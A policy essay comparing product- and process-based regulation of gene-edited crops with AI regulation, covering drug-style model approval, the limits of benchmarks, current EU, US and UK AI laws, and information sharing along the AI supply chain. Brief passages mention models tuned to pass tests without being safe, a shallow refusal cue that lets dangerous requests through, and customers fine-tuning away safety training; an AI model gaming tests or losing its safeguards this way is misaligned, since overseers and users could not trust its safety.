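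One of Coglianese and Crum's own examples shows how hard it is to judge a plan on paper. In 2018 a self-driving test car killed a woman who was crossing a road in Arizona at night. The software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but failed to identify her correctly. The backup driver was allegedly watching television on her phone. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside review of the company's plan might have led to more testing at night. It might have, but a plan to keep a human in the car at all times could also have reassured a reviewer.

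### Crops and the technique that made them

Governments have argued for decades over whether rules for genetically modified crops should follow the product or the process. In 1986 the White House issued a framework that relied mostly on existing laws. Officials would judge a crop by its characteristics and intended use, not by the technique used to make it.

In practice the technique still mattered. A 1987 US Department of Agriculture rule covered a genetically engineered plant only if its maker had used a plant pest, such as a bacterium that causes plant disease. Breeders often used one of these bacteria to carry genes into plants, so the rule covered most early crops. But in 2011 the department decided that the rule did not cover a herbicide-tolerant lawn grass made by Scotts, because the company had inserted the genes with a gene gun and used no material from plant pests. The method did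 not affect how easily the grass could spread. The department moved closer to a product-based rule in 2020, but a federal court struck that rule down in December 2024.

Canada has come closer to a purely product-based trigger. Its officials review plants with novel traits, however the breeder produced them. A trait counts as novel if it is new to that crop in Canada and could affect safety. In the 1990s, for example, officials reviewed a herbicide-tolerant canola produced by exposing plant cells to a chemical that causes mutations. The disadvantage is that breeders who use traditional methods also have to work out whether their plants count as novel.

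That extra work is useful because traditional breeding can produce dangerous food. The Lenape potato, which was bred by ordinary crossing, was withdrawn from the American market in 1970 because it contained too much of a natural toxin. A rule that applied only to genetically modified plants would not have covered it.

The EU based its rules for genetically modified organisms (GMOs) on the technique used to make them. Its 2001 directive requires a risk assessment and authorisation for GMOs, but exempts older ways of causing mutations, such as radiation, because they have a long safety record. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the exemption did not cover mutation techniques developed mostly since 2001, including gene editing. A breeder could therefore use radiation to make many random changes to a plant's DNA without authorisation, but needed authorisation to change a single DNA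 letter with gene editing.

The distinction made some sense in 2001, since a technique's short record is a reason for caution. That reason weakens as experience accumulates, but the legal trigger stays the same until lawmakers change it.

### The EU's new rules for edited plants

The EU changed its approach in June 2026 with the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (Regulation 2026/1388). It covers plants that breeders have altered by changing DNA at chosen places or by adding genes from plants that could cross with them. Plants with genes from unrelated species stay under the old rules. The regulation applies from 17 July 2028 and sorts edited plants into two categories.

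| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Which edited plants | Those with changes that nature or conventional breeding could also produce | All others |
| Before sale | Officials verify that the plant belongs in this category | Risk assessment and authorisation |
| Labels | Seeds and other planting material | The plants and products made from them |
| Organic farming | Banned | Banned |

In a category 1 plant, breeders may delete any amount of DNA but may replace or insert no more than 20 letters at a time, unless the new DNA comes from plants they could already cross with the crop. They may make at most 20 changes for each set of chromosomes, so bread wheat, which has six sets, could have up to 120. Plants edited to tolerate herbicides or to produce a known insecticide go into category 2, however small the change.

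AgNavigator's *EU embraces ‘product-based’ gene editing rules* (2026) reports that seed companies such as Bayer, Syngenta and Corteva had long wanted rules based on a plant's genetics rather than the technique used to produce it. The new EU rules only partly do this. If one breeder edits a single letter of a crop's DNA to make it tolerate a herbicide, and another gets the same change by treating seeds with a chemical, the first plant needs full authorisation and the second is exempt from the GMO rules. Yet the regulation's preamble states that herbicide-tolerant crops can lead to resistant weeds "regardless of the breeding technique".

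Consumer groups have the opposite complaint. Ingredients Network's *EU pushes ahead on ‘more innovative plant breeding’* (2026) reports that Germany's consumer federation thinks the EU is weakening risk assessment. The federation has a point about category 1, because officials will check the plant's DNA and its intended traits, but not whether the plant is safe to eat or grow. Breeders can get this approval before running a field trial. The number of changes is also only a rough guide to danger. In people, a change to one letter of DNA can cause sickle cell disease, while many larger changes have no noticeable effect.

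Still, conventional plants with the same DNA don't go through this check, so it's hard to see why only the edited plants should need a full risk assessment. Category 1 plants also remain subject to ordinary food and seed law. For example, if an edit significantly changes a food's nutritional value or its level of undesirable substances, the food needs a separate safety assessment. England already treats Category 1 plants in much the same way, according to Defra's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026).

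The rules for Category 2 plants are also becoming less strict than the old regime. The European Commission's *Implementation Strategy for Regulation (EU) 2026/1388* explains that officials will be able to tailor the risk assessment to the plant and waive post-sale environmental monitoring. The Commission must still specify how breeders should prove a plant's category, and plans to do so in early 2028.

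### The trigger and the examination

A government has to decide what triggers a review, and then what the reviewers will examine. People arguing over product and process often treat these as one decision.

| Rule | What triggers it | What reviewers examine |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules for GMO crops | The breeding technique | Mainly the plant, including whether it is toxic or could spread |
| Canada's rule for novel traits | A new trait | Mainly the plant |
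| DO-178C, for flight software | The software's role in the aircraft | Mainly how the manufacturer wrote and checked it |
| EU ban on edited plants in organic farming | The breeding technique | The breeding technique |

Under the EU's GMO rules, a plant needs a review because of how the breeder made it, but the breeder must then show what the plant is like. DO-178C takes nearly the opposite approach to flight software. What the software will do determines whether it needs a review, and the aircraft manufacturer must then show how it made the software. Both combinations can make sense. For example, evidence about how flight software was made matters because testing alone cannot show that the software is safe enough.

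The ban on gene editing in organic food serves a different purpose. Some customers object to the technique itself, so no safety test would satisfy them. Some readers might similarly want to know that AI wrote a novel, however good it is. A label would be enough for them, so their preference is not a reason to require safety reviews of the model.

Separating the two choices also makes the dispute over AI easier to follow. A law could apply only to chatbots that give medical advice, but require evidence about how the developer trained the underlying model. Or it could apply to every large developer, as an entity-based rule would, but require evidence only about how their models behave in tests. Ng's motor analogy is about the trigger. Even if he is right that regulators should start from the use, they may still need to know how the developer built the model.

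### What carries over to AI?

Europe's experience with gene-edited plants is a warning against regulating a drug or a beam differently merely because AI helped design it. European laboratories reported in 2023 that they could not tell an edited plant from a conventional one with identical DNA, so the old rules depended on breeders to be honest about their methods. Officials can't tell by examining a molecule or a steel beam whether AI helped design it either. A special rule for AI designs would therefore burden only the companies that admitted using AI. It would also add little protection where a trial or a structural calculation already catches the errors.

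The comparison works less well when the product is a general-purpose model. A breeder who edits a tomato usually wants to change one or two traits, and can grow the tomato for several seasons to see what happens. A model has many more abilities, and they depend on the user's instructions, the tools that other firms connect to it, and any further training.

An AI equivalent of the EU's list of excluded traits would be strict rules for any model that can give detailed help with biological weapons, however small the model is. But the EU's list covers only traits that the breeder intends. This works fairly well for herbicide tolerance, because breeders spend years developing it deliberately. AI developers rarely intend to create dangerous abilities, so a similar rule for models would have to cover abilities that appear unexpectedly, and somebody would have to test for them.

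If a farmer crosses a category 1 plant with an ordinary one, the regulation requires no new check of the offspring, but it does require one if a breeder edits the plant again. A law on AI could likewise require a new test after further training but not after small changes to the surrounding software. However, a small change to an AI product can matter a great deal. For example, a downstream developer could connect a model to an infusion pump without retraining it.

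### Could regulators approve a model like a drug?

Some people have proposed an agency like the FDA that would have to approve the most advanced models before their release. *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024), a preliminary draft by a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA's regulation of drugs, examines what such an agency would need. Carpenter defines approval regulation as the power to make a company run experiments before it sells a product, combined with the power to allow or forbid the sale based on the results.

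One problem is deciding what the product is. Thousands of patients can take the same drug molecule, so researchers can combine their results. But anyone can adapt a model cheaply, and it is unclear which adaptations would need a new approval. Requiring approval for all of them would swamp the agency, which would probably then miss dangerous ones. But if no adaptation needed approval, a company could get a safe version approved and then release a different one.

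Carpenter's most serious doubt is about the harms. Toxicologists know that many drugs damage the liver and how to measure the damage. After a century of such work, a regulator can estimate the probability of most harms from a new drug and weigh them against its benefits. Nobody has a comparable list of harms for advanced AI, and a regulator cannot add up the probabilities of harms nobody has thought of. Carpenter suggests that people, perhaps with the help of AI, should imagine and describe possible disasters, as military planners do in war games. This would help a regulator choose tests, but it would not show how likely each disaster is.

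A regulator would also have to know that a model exists and that its developer ran the required tests. Drug companies conduct trials in hospitals, with many outsiders involved, whereas an AI company can train and test a model privately. Even drug regulators struggle to get all the studies they ask for. Carpenter cites research finding that companies had completed only 26 of 85 promised follow-up studies five years after the FDA approved their drugs in 2008.

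Refusing approval would also achieve less for an AI model than for a drug. A rejected drug usually goes unused and harms nobody, but someone could still steal a rejected model, or its developer could keep using it internally.

Carpenter does not rule out requiring approval for AI models. The most advanced models are so expensive to train that a few companies may continue to dominate, and a regulator could watch that few fairly closely. Companies that want approval for their next model would also have a reason to behave well with the current one.

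The FDA gained its powers gradually. A 1906 law let the government act against bad medicines only after they were on sale. From 1938, companies had to show that new drugs were safe, and from 1962 they also had to show that the drugs worked. Scientists developed better ways to test drugs throughout this period. Carpenter suggests that AI regulators could similarly start by making developers register their models and report harms, then use what they learn to design better tests. This seems sensible for harms that start small and happen often, but it would work poorly for a catastrophe, which might happen before regulators had any reports to learn from.

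### What does a good test score prove?

A drug-style agency would rely on tests, and AI tests are often benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that crash tests and clinical trials provide useful evidence about cars and drugs, but that a good benchmark score does not show that a model is safe.

Their explanation is that crash tests and drug trials rest on a theory of cause and effect. The force on a car in a crash equals its mass times its deceleration, so a car that protects its passengers at 50 km/h should also protect them in a similar crash at 30 km/h, even if nobody has tested it at that speed. Drug researchers know that body weight affects the right dose, so they can include patients of different weights in their trials. But a language model learns whatever patterns in its training data help it predict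 the next word. Its developers don't choose these patterns and may not know what they are, so they can't be sure which untested questions are similar to the tested ones.

Stanovsky and colleagues give the invented example of a talking toy that must refuse dangerous requests. The regulator tests it with three dangerous requests, such as "Can you help me build a bomb?", and three harmless ones, such as a request for a chocolate cake recipe. The toy gets all six right. But all the dangerous requests contain the word "help" and none of the harmless ones do, so the toy may have learned only to refuse requests with that word. It may then give a child instructions for building a bomb if the request doesn't include "help".

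More test questions would expose this mistake, but Stanovsky and colleagues argue that no benchmark can be large enough to rule out others like it. Developers also tend to adjust a model until it passes, which can teach it the quirks of the test. Carmakers had likewise become good at passing the older frontal crash tests by 2012, when an American insurers' institute introduced one in which only the front corner of the car hits a barrier. Only 3 of the first 11 cars did acceptably well. The theory of force and mass had not changed, but it could not predict how the cars would do in a type of crash their designers had not prepared for.

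Stanovsky and colleagues are right that benchmarks prove less than people often assume, but they overstate the importance of the missing theory. Doctors used some effective drugs for decades without understanding how they worked. A randomised trial can show that a drug helps without explaining how, and its results apply to future patients who resemble those in the trial. A regulator could test the toy similarly. If a random sample of 3,000 real conversations included no dangerous answers, the regulator could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 such conversations would include one.

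That result would be useful, but if children had 100,000 conversations with the toy each day, up to 100 of them could still include a dangerous answer. The figure would also apply only to conversations like those in the sample, so the regulator would learn little from it about a new version of the toy or about a teenager trying to trick it. Random sampling is therefore much better at measuring ordinary errors in a narrow product than at ruling out misuse of a general-purpose model.

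Stanovsky and colleagues propose rules based on use. In high-risk uses such as medical devices, a person would have to oversee the AI however well it did on benchmarks. In low-risk uses such as games, a warning label would be enough. The first rule depends on the person catching the AI's errors, but Stanovsky and colleagues worry about people becoming a "rubber stamp". A hospital would need to test the doctor and the AI together to find out whether the doctor makes the results better or worse.

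A failed test can still be a good reason to stop a release. If a model gives testers detailed help with a biological weapon, the regulator doesn't need to understand how the model works to know that it is dangerous. A model that refuses every time may still be dangerous, because the testers may not have asked in the right way. The regulator could therefore block models that fail such tests without certifying that the others are safe. For models that pass, it would still have to rely on developers to keep looking for problems and on auditors to make sure that they do.

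## Where do present AI laws attach, and what do they pass on to those who check?

No major government has settled on regulating only AI's uses, only its models or only its developers. The EU regulates uses and models, three American states regulate large developers, and Britain leaves most AI to the regulators of each industry. When a hospital has to check an AI product, these laws help it only a little in finding out how the underlying model tends to fail, because much of the information goes to governments.

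| Rule | What triggers it | What it requires | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for high-risk AI | The use | Risk management, testing, human oversight and an assessment before sale | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | The model | Documentation, plus safety tests for the most capable models | Since August 2025 |
| US executive order | The model's hacking abilities | Nothing compulsory; developers may give the government early access | Since June 2026 |
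| California's SB 53 | The developer's size and the computation behind its models | A published safety framework; incident reports within 15 days | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same | A published safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours | From January 2027 |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Much the same | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | From January 2027 |
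| British sector rules | The industry | Whatever each regulator already demands | Now |

### Europe regulates uses and models

Under the EU's AI Act, a company that sells AI for a high-risk use must manage its risks, test its accuracy, keep records of how it operates and let people oversee it. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* distinguishes two groups of high-risk systems: stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, and AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

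A company must have its system assessed before selling it, but for most stand-alone systems the company does the assessment itself. A firm selling software to rank job applicants, for example, can approve its own product. AI in a medical device more often needs approval from an outside body.

An amendment of July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these rules. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone systems, 16 months later than first planned. For AI in regulated products, the rules will apply from 2 August 2028, a delay of a year. Systems on the market by then will come under the rules only if their design changes significantly.

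The rules for general-purpose models started earlier. Developers have had to document their models since 2 August 2025, and the authorities have been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations poses "systemic risk". Developers of such models must also test them for serious dangers, protect them from theft and report serious incidents to the authorities.

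Because of the delay, the Act will regulate the language model inside a hiring program more than the hiring program itself until December 2027. It does ban some uses outright. Since 2 December 2026, these have included AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual deepfakes of people who have not consented.

### American states regulate large developers

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law aimed at the biggest AI developers. New York's will apply to frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). California's protects employees who report dangers. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois goes furthest because it is the first state to require annual independent audits.

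These laws resemble the entity-based rules that Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed, but they use revenue instead of research spending. A well-funded startup could therefore train a dangerous model before it had enough revenue for the heaviest duties to apply. The laws are also management-based, since each developer writes its own safety framework. Coglianese and Crum thought such rules needed audits, which so far only Illinois will require.

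The state laws mainly address catastrophes, so they offer little to a hospital checking doses. California requires developers to report certain incidents, including injuries caused by a loss of control over a model. Developers would probably not have to report that a model had started to misplace decimal points. Even when a report is required, it goes to the state, not to the firms that use the model.

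### How voluntary is the federal scheme?

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, concerns models with advanced hacking abilities. It gave several agencies 60 days to design a classified test of these abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

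An earlier draft of the executive order reportedly asked for up to 90 days, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Trump postponed signing the order in May because he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. The final text states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

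This trigger is better than a compute threshold in one respect because the agencies measure the dangerous ability directly. Since the government runs the test, developers also have less opportunity to avoid finding the ability. But the order provides for sharing the results only with AI developers and researchers, "as appropriate", so a hospital will not learn from it how a model performed. The hospital may gain more from other parts of the order, which set up a clearinghouse to coordinate fixes for software flaws and direct officials to help places such as rural hospitals get better security tools.

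The scheme soon looked less voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which cut off public access to them at the time. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it reportedly got approval for a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps amount to a form of licensing that Congress has not authorized and that a president could use to reward friends and punish critics.

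The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, often criticizes Trump, but it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Its complaint about secrecy is hard to dismiss. The agencies finished the voluntary framework in August, but the White House had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), or by 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Companies that build on a model can't rely on a government review if they don't know what it covers.

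Just Security argues that a compulsory scheme would have to be based on a law passed by Congress. Several proposals would provide one, but none has passed. A bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would have the Energy Department run mandatory reviews of advanced AI. Two newer bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, also deal with the most advanced models. Pillsbury reports that a bipartisan draft from June would create a federal framework and temporarily override some state AI laws. Any bill not passed by early January, when the new Congress begins, will have to be reintroduced.

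### Britain relies on its existing regulators

Britain has no general AI law. Its medicines regulator handles medical software and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) handles financial firms, each under its own rules. This means that people who know the industry do the checks. But a general-purpose model doesn't belong to any one industry, which is why Sheldon Mills of the FCA asked whether such models need regulating directly.

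In 2024 the British government said it planned to put requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but it has not passed a law to do so. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement instead. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026), Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, independent checks, beneficial uses of AI, and the disclosure of risks and incidents. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles to come before a British AI bill, although a parliamentary committee called in September for one.

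A proposed agreement on disclosing incidents could help people who check AI products, but only if the disclosures reach them as well as governments.

### When the supplier replaces the model

Suppose a firm builds the hospital's dosing assistant on a model that another company provides over the internet. The firm tests the assistant on 2,000 past prescriptions, including 100 for children. The assistant recommends 10 wrong doses, including one for a child. The pharmacists learn that most of the mistakes involve patients with weak kidneys, so they check those patients' doses most carefully.

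The developer then replaces the model with a newer one. On the same prescriptions, the new model would make 8 mistakes, 5 of them for children. The overall error rate falls from 0.5% to 0.4%, but the rate for children rises from 1% to 5%. If the hospital gives children 50 doses a day, wrong recommendations for them increase from one every two days to five. The pharmacists are still concentrating on kidney patients.

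The firm could discover this by rerunning its 2,000 prescriptions, but first it has to know that the model has changed. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) lists information that a model's supplier could share with such a firm. (The paper was published by the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank, with support from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would be subject to the rules it discusses.) Four items on the list matter most here.

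| What the firm needs | Why it needs it | What the AI Act provides |
|---|---|---|
| Known limits | To decide what to test, such as doses that depend on a child's weight | Documentation that gives a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations |
| Test results | To see where performance varies, and how the developer measured it | Nothing specific in the minimum documentation; authorities can ask for the results |
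| Notice of changes | To repeat its own tests before patients depend on the new model | Up-to-date documentation, but no explicit duty to warn the firm |
| Incident reports | To learn of failures in other products that use the same model | No general duty to share them with the firm |

Schnurr distinguishes information that a supplier sends unasked ("push") from information that the firm has to request ("pull"). Requests work well when the firm knows what to look for, such as after a pharmacist notices a strange dose. They work badly for a change of model or a failure at another hospital, because the firm doesn't know there is anything to ask about.

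### Where the AI Act's duties stop

The main duty, set out in the European Commission's *Article 53*, requires developers to keep documentation up to date and make it available to firms that intend to build on their models. Developers can protect their trade secrets. The duty does not apply to free and open-source models unless they pose systemic risk.

The minimum contents listed in the European Commission's *Annex XII* are fairly limited. They include the model's intended tasks, release date, size, accepted formats and type of training data, but not test results, even though developers must record these and give them to the authorities on request. A firm could receive everything on the list without learning that the new model is worse at children's doses.

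Under the *Model Documentation Form* in a voluntary code of practice, developers that have signed the code should also give the firms they supply the information meant for them without waiting for a request. A firm can ask for more if it explains why it needs it, and the developer normally has 14 days to answer, according to Freshfields. In the invented example, the assistant would recommend about 35 wrong doses for children in that time, compared with 7 under the old model, unless the hospital stopped using it.

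The high-risk rules should eventually help more. The European Commission's *Article 25* requires the firm and its supplier to sign a written agreement on the information, technical access and other help the firm needs to comply with the Act. The 2026 amendment explicitly added AI models to this duty. An agreement could require notice before any change of model, but the Act leaves the details to the two companies, and a small firm may have little power to insist on notice. Because the duty is part of the high-risk rules, a firm that sells a medical device probably can't rely on it until August 2028.

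Article 25 is more specific about companies that turn an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, as a hospital might if it used a general chatbot to set doses. The original supplier must provide technical documentation, describe known limitations and ways the system fails, and give access for testing. But it can avoid these duties by clearly stating that customers may not put the system to high-risk uses. This is reasonable if the supplier wants no part in medicine, but much less so if it knew that hospitals were using the system and was happy to be paid for it. Schnurr thinks that, at least for the written agreements, such a statement should not excuse a supplier that knew of the use and accepted it.

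Information can also fail to pass between companies. The firm may buy access to the model from a cloud company and have no contract with the developer. Schnurr would therefore have each company get information from its own supplier and pass it on, and would limit the duty under Article 25 to suppliers with a direct contract for the high-risk system. This is practical, since a firm can't sign agreements with companies it doesn't know about. But Schnurr admits that the Act largely doesn't specify what duties companies further up the chain have to one another. If the developer's contract with the cloud company doesn't cover changes of model, the cloud company may have no information about them to pass on.

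The largest gap concerns incidents. Firms must report serious incidents involving high-risk AI to the authorities, but the Act doesn't create a separate duty for their suppliers to help investigate. CERRE (2025) points out that developers of models without systemic risk and the firms that use them need not share incident reports with each other. Firms may also struggle to find out what happened, because the records of the model's responses may be on the developer's computers. Schnurr suggests a shared database of AI incidents, like those in aviation, so that hospitals could learn from one another's mistakes.

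Changing the model might itself require a new assessment. Under the Act, a high-risk system needs one after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the first assessment did not plan for and that affects compliance or the system's purpose. The change plans that the FDA approves in advance for medical devices have a similar aim. Both depend on the firm knowing about the change. A law could close much of this gap by requiring developers to give notice before they replace a model in a high-risk product, and to keep the old version running long enough for firms to test the new one. It would need an exception for urgent security fixes. Running old models costs money, but the expense seems modest compared with the risk of a dosing assistant changing without warning.

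### Should the model itself move down the chain?

While the EU was still drafting the Act, Engler (2022), in *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move*, proposed a more drastic solution. Developers who wanted to sell a model for use in fields such as hiring, medicine, education or finance would have to give customers a copy of the model and documentation about its data and training.

Engler argues that good design by the developer can't guarantee that a language model will do well at every task it might be used for, such as searching legal documents, grading essays or detecting abusive speech, so the firm selling the finished product has to test it. With its own copy, the firm could examine the model's workings, remove parts of it, or use another AI model to look for weaknesses. Some of these tests are impossible when the firm can only use the model over the internet, and charges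 based on the amount of data discourage large tests. Once the firm had the model and its documentation, it could take full responsibility for the product, and regulators would have to deal with only one company.

This would prevent the surprise in the hospital example, because the firm's copy would stay the same until the firm replaced it. But a firm doesn't learn of the model's failures elsewhere just by having a copy, so each firm might have to discover the same fault separately. Small firms may also lack the computers to run the largest models and the experts to examine them.

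Security is a stronger objection to the proposal now than it was in 2022. Thieves can steal any copy of a model, and some models can now find serious flaws in other people's software. Engler admits that the proposal would do nothing to prevent misuse and would probably make it slightly worse. The Act's requirement that developers give access for testing is a more cautious version of the same idea, since the firm can test the model without receiving a copy.

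### Rules for firms that modify models

The firm could also cause the problem itself by fine-tuning the model. In the EU, a firm that modifies someone else's model can legally become a model developer. The usual test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original, according to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that even then, the firm's duties as a developer cover only the modification. Fine-tuning takes so little computation compared with the original training that very few firms are likely to reach that threshold. Most will face the Act's rules only if they sell a product for a high-risk use.

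Williams and colleagues also favour a light approach to these firms at first. Rules for so many firms would be expensive to enforce and could drive startups out of the market, and some firms may not know enough about the underlying model to follow them. There are also few verifiable cases of harm from modified models, perhaps partly because it is hard to prove that the modification caused the harm.

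The first step would be voluntary guidance, which doesn't need a new law and lets governments try out requirements before making them compulsory. It could advise firms to build only on models that come with documentation and a way to report incidents. That might help a small firm get information from a large developer, and courts could use the guidance to judge whether a company had been careful enough.

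Guidance alone may not change much, so Williams and colleagues would also place duties on the original developers, who are fewer and richer. Developers would have to work out how others might modify their models in dangerous ways, and add safeguards where they can. For example, they could monitor fine-tuning on their own computers and cut off a customer who removed a model's safety training. They could also leave a safety margin, so that a model stays acceptably safe if a customer makes it somewhat more capable.

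These duties have limits too. Developers can't foresee every modification or monitor a model that anyone can download. They might also ban harmless changes, which would increase their power over smaller firms. Williams and colleagues therefore propose that governments watch for harm and be ready to regulate some modifiers directly. Direct regulation would apply to a firm only if the original model was already regulated and the firm had knowingly and significantly weakened the model's safeguards or had another reason to think that its change created an unacceptable risk. The firm would then have to register and show either that the modified model was still safe enough or that it had dealt with the extra risk.

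This is a sensible way to single out people who deliberately remove a model's safeguards. It is less good at catching firms that weaken them by accident, because a firm that never checks may have no reason to suspect a problem. Guidance could direct every modifier to repeat the original safety tests after fine-tuning, but modifiers can do that only if the developer shares the tests.
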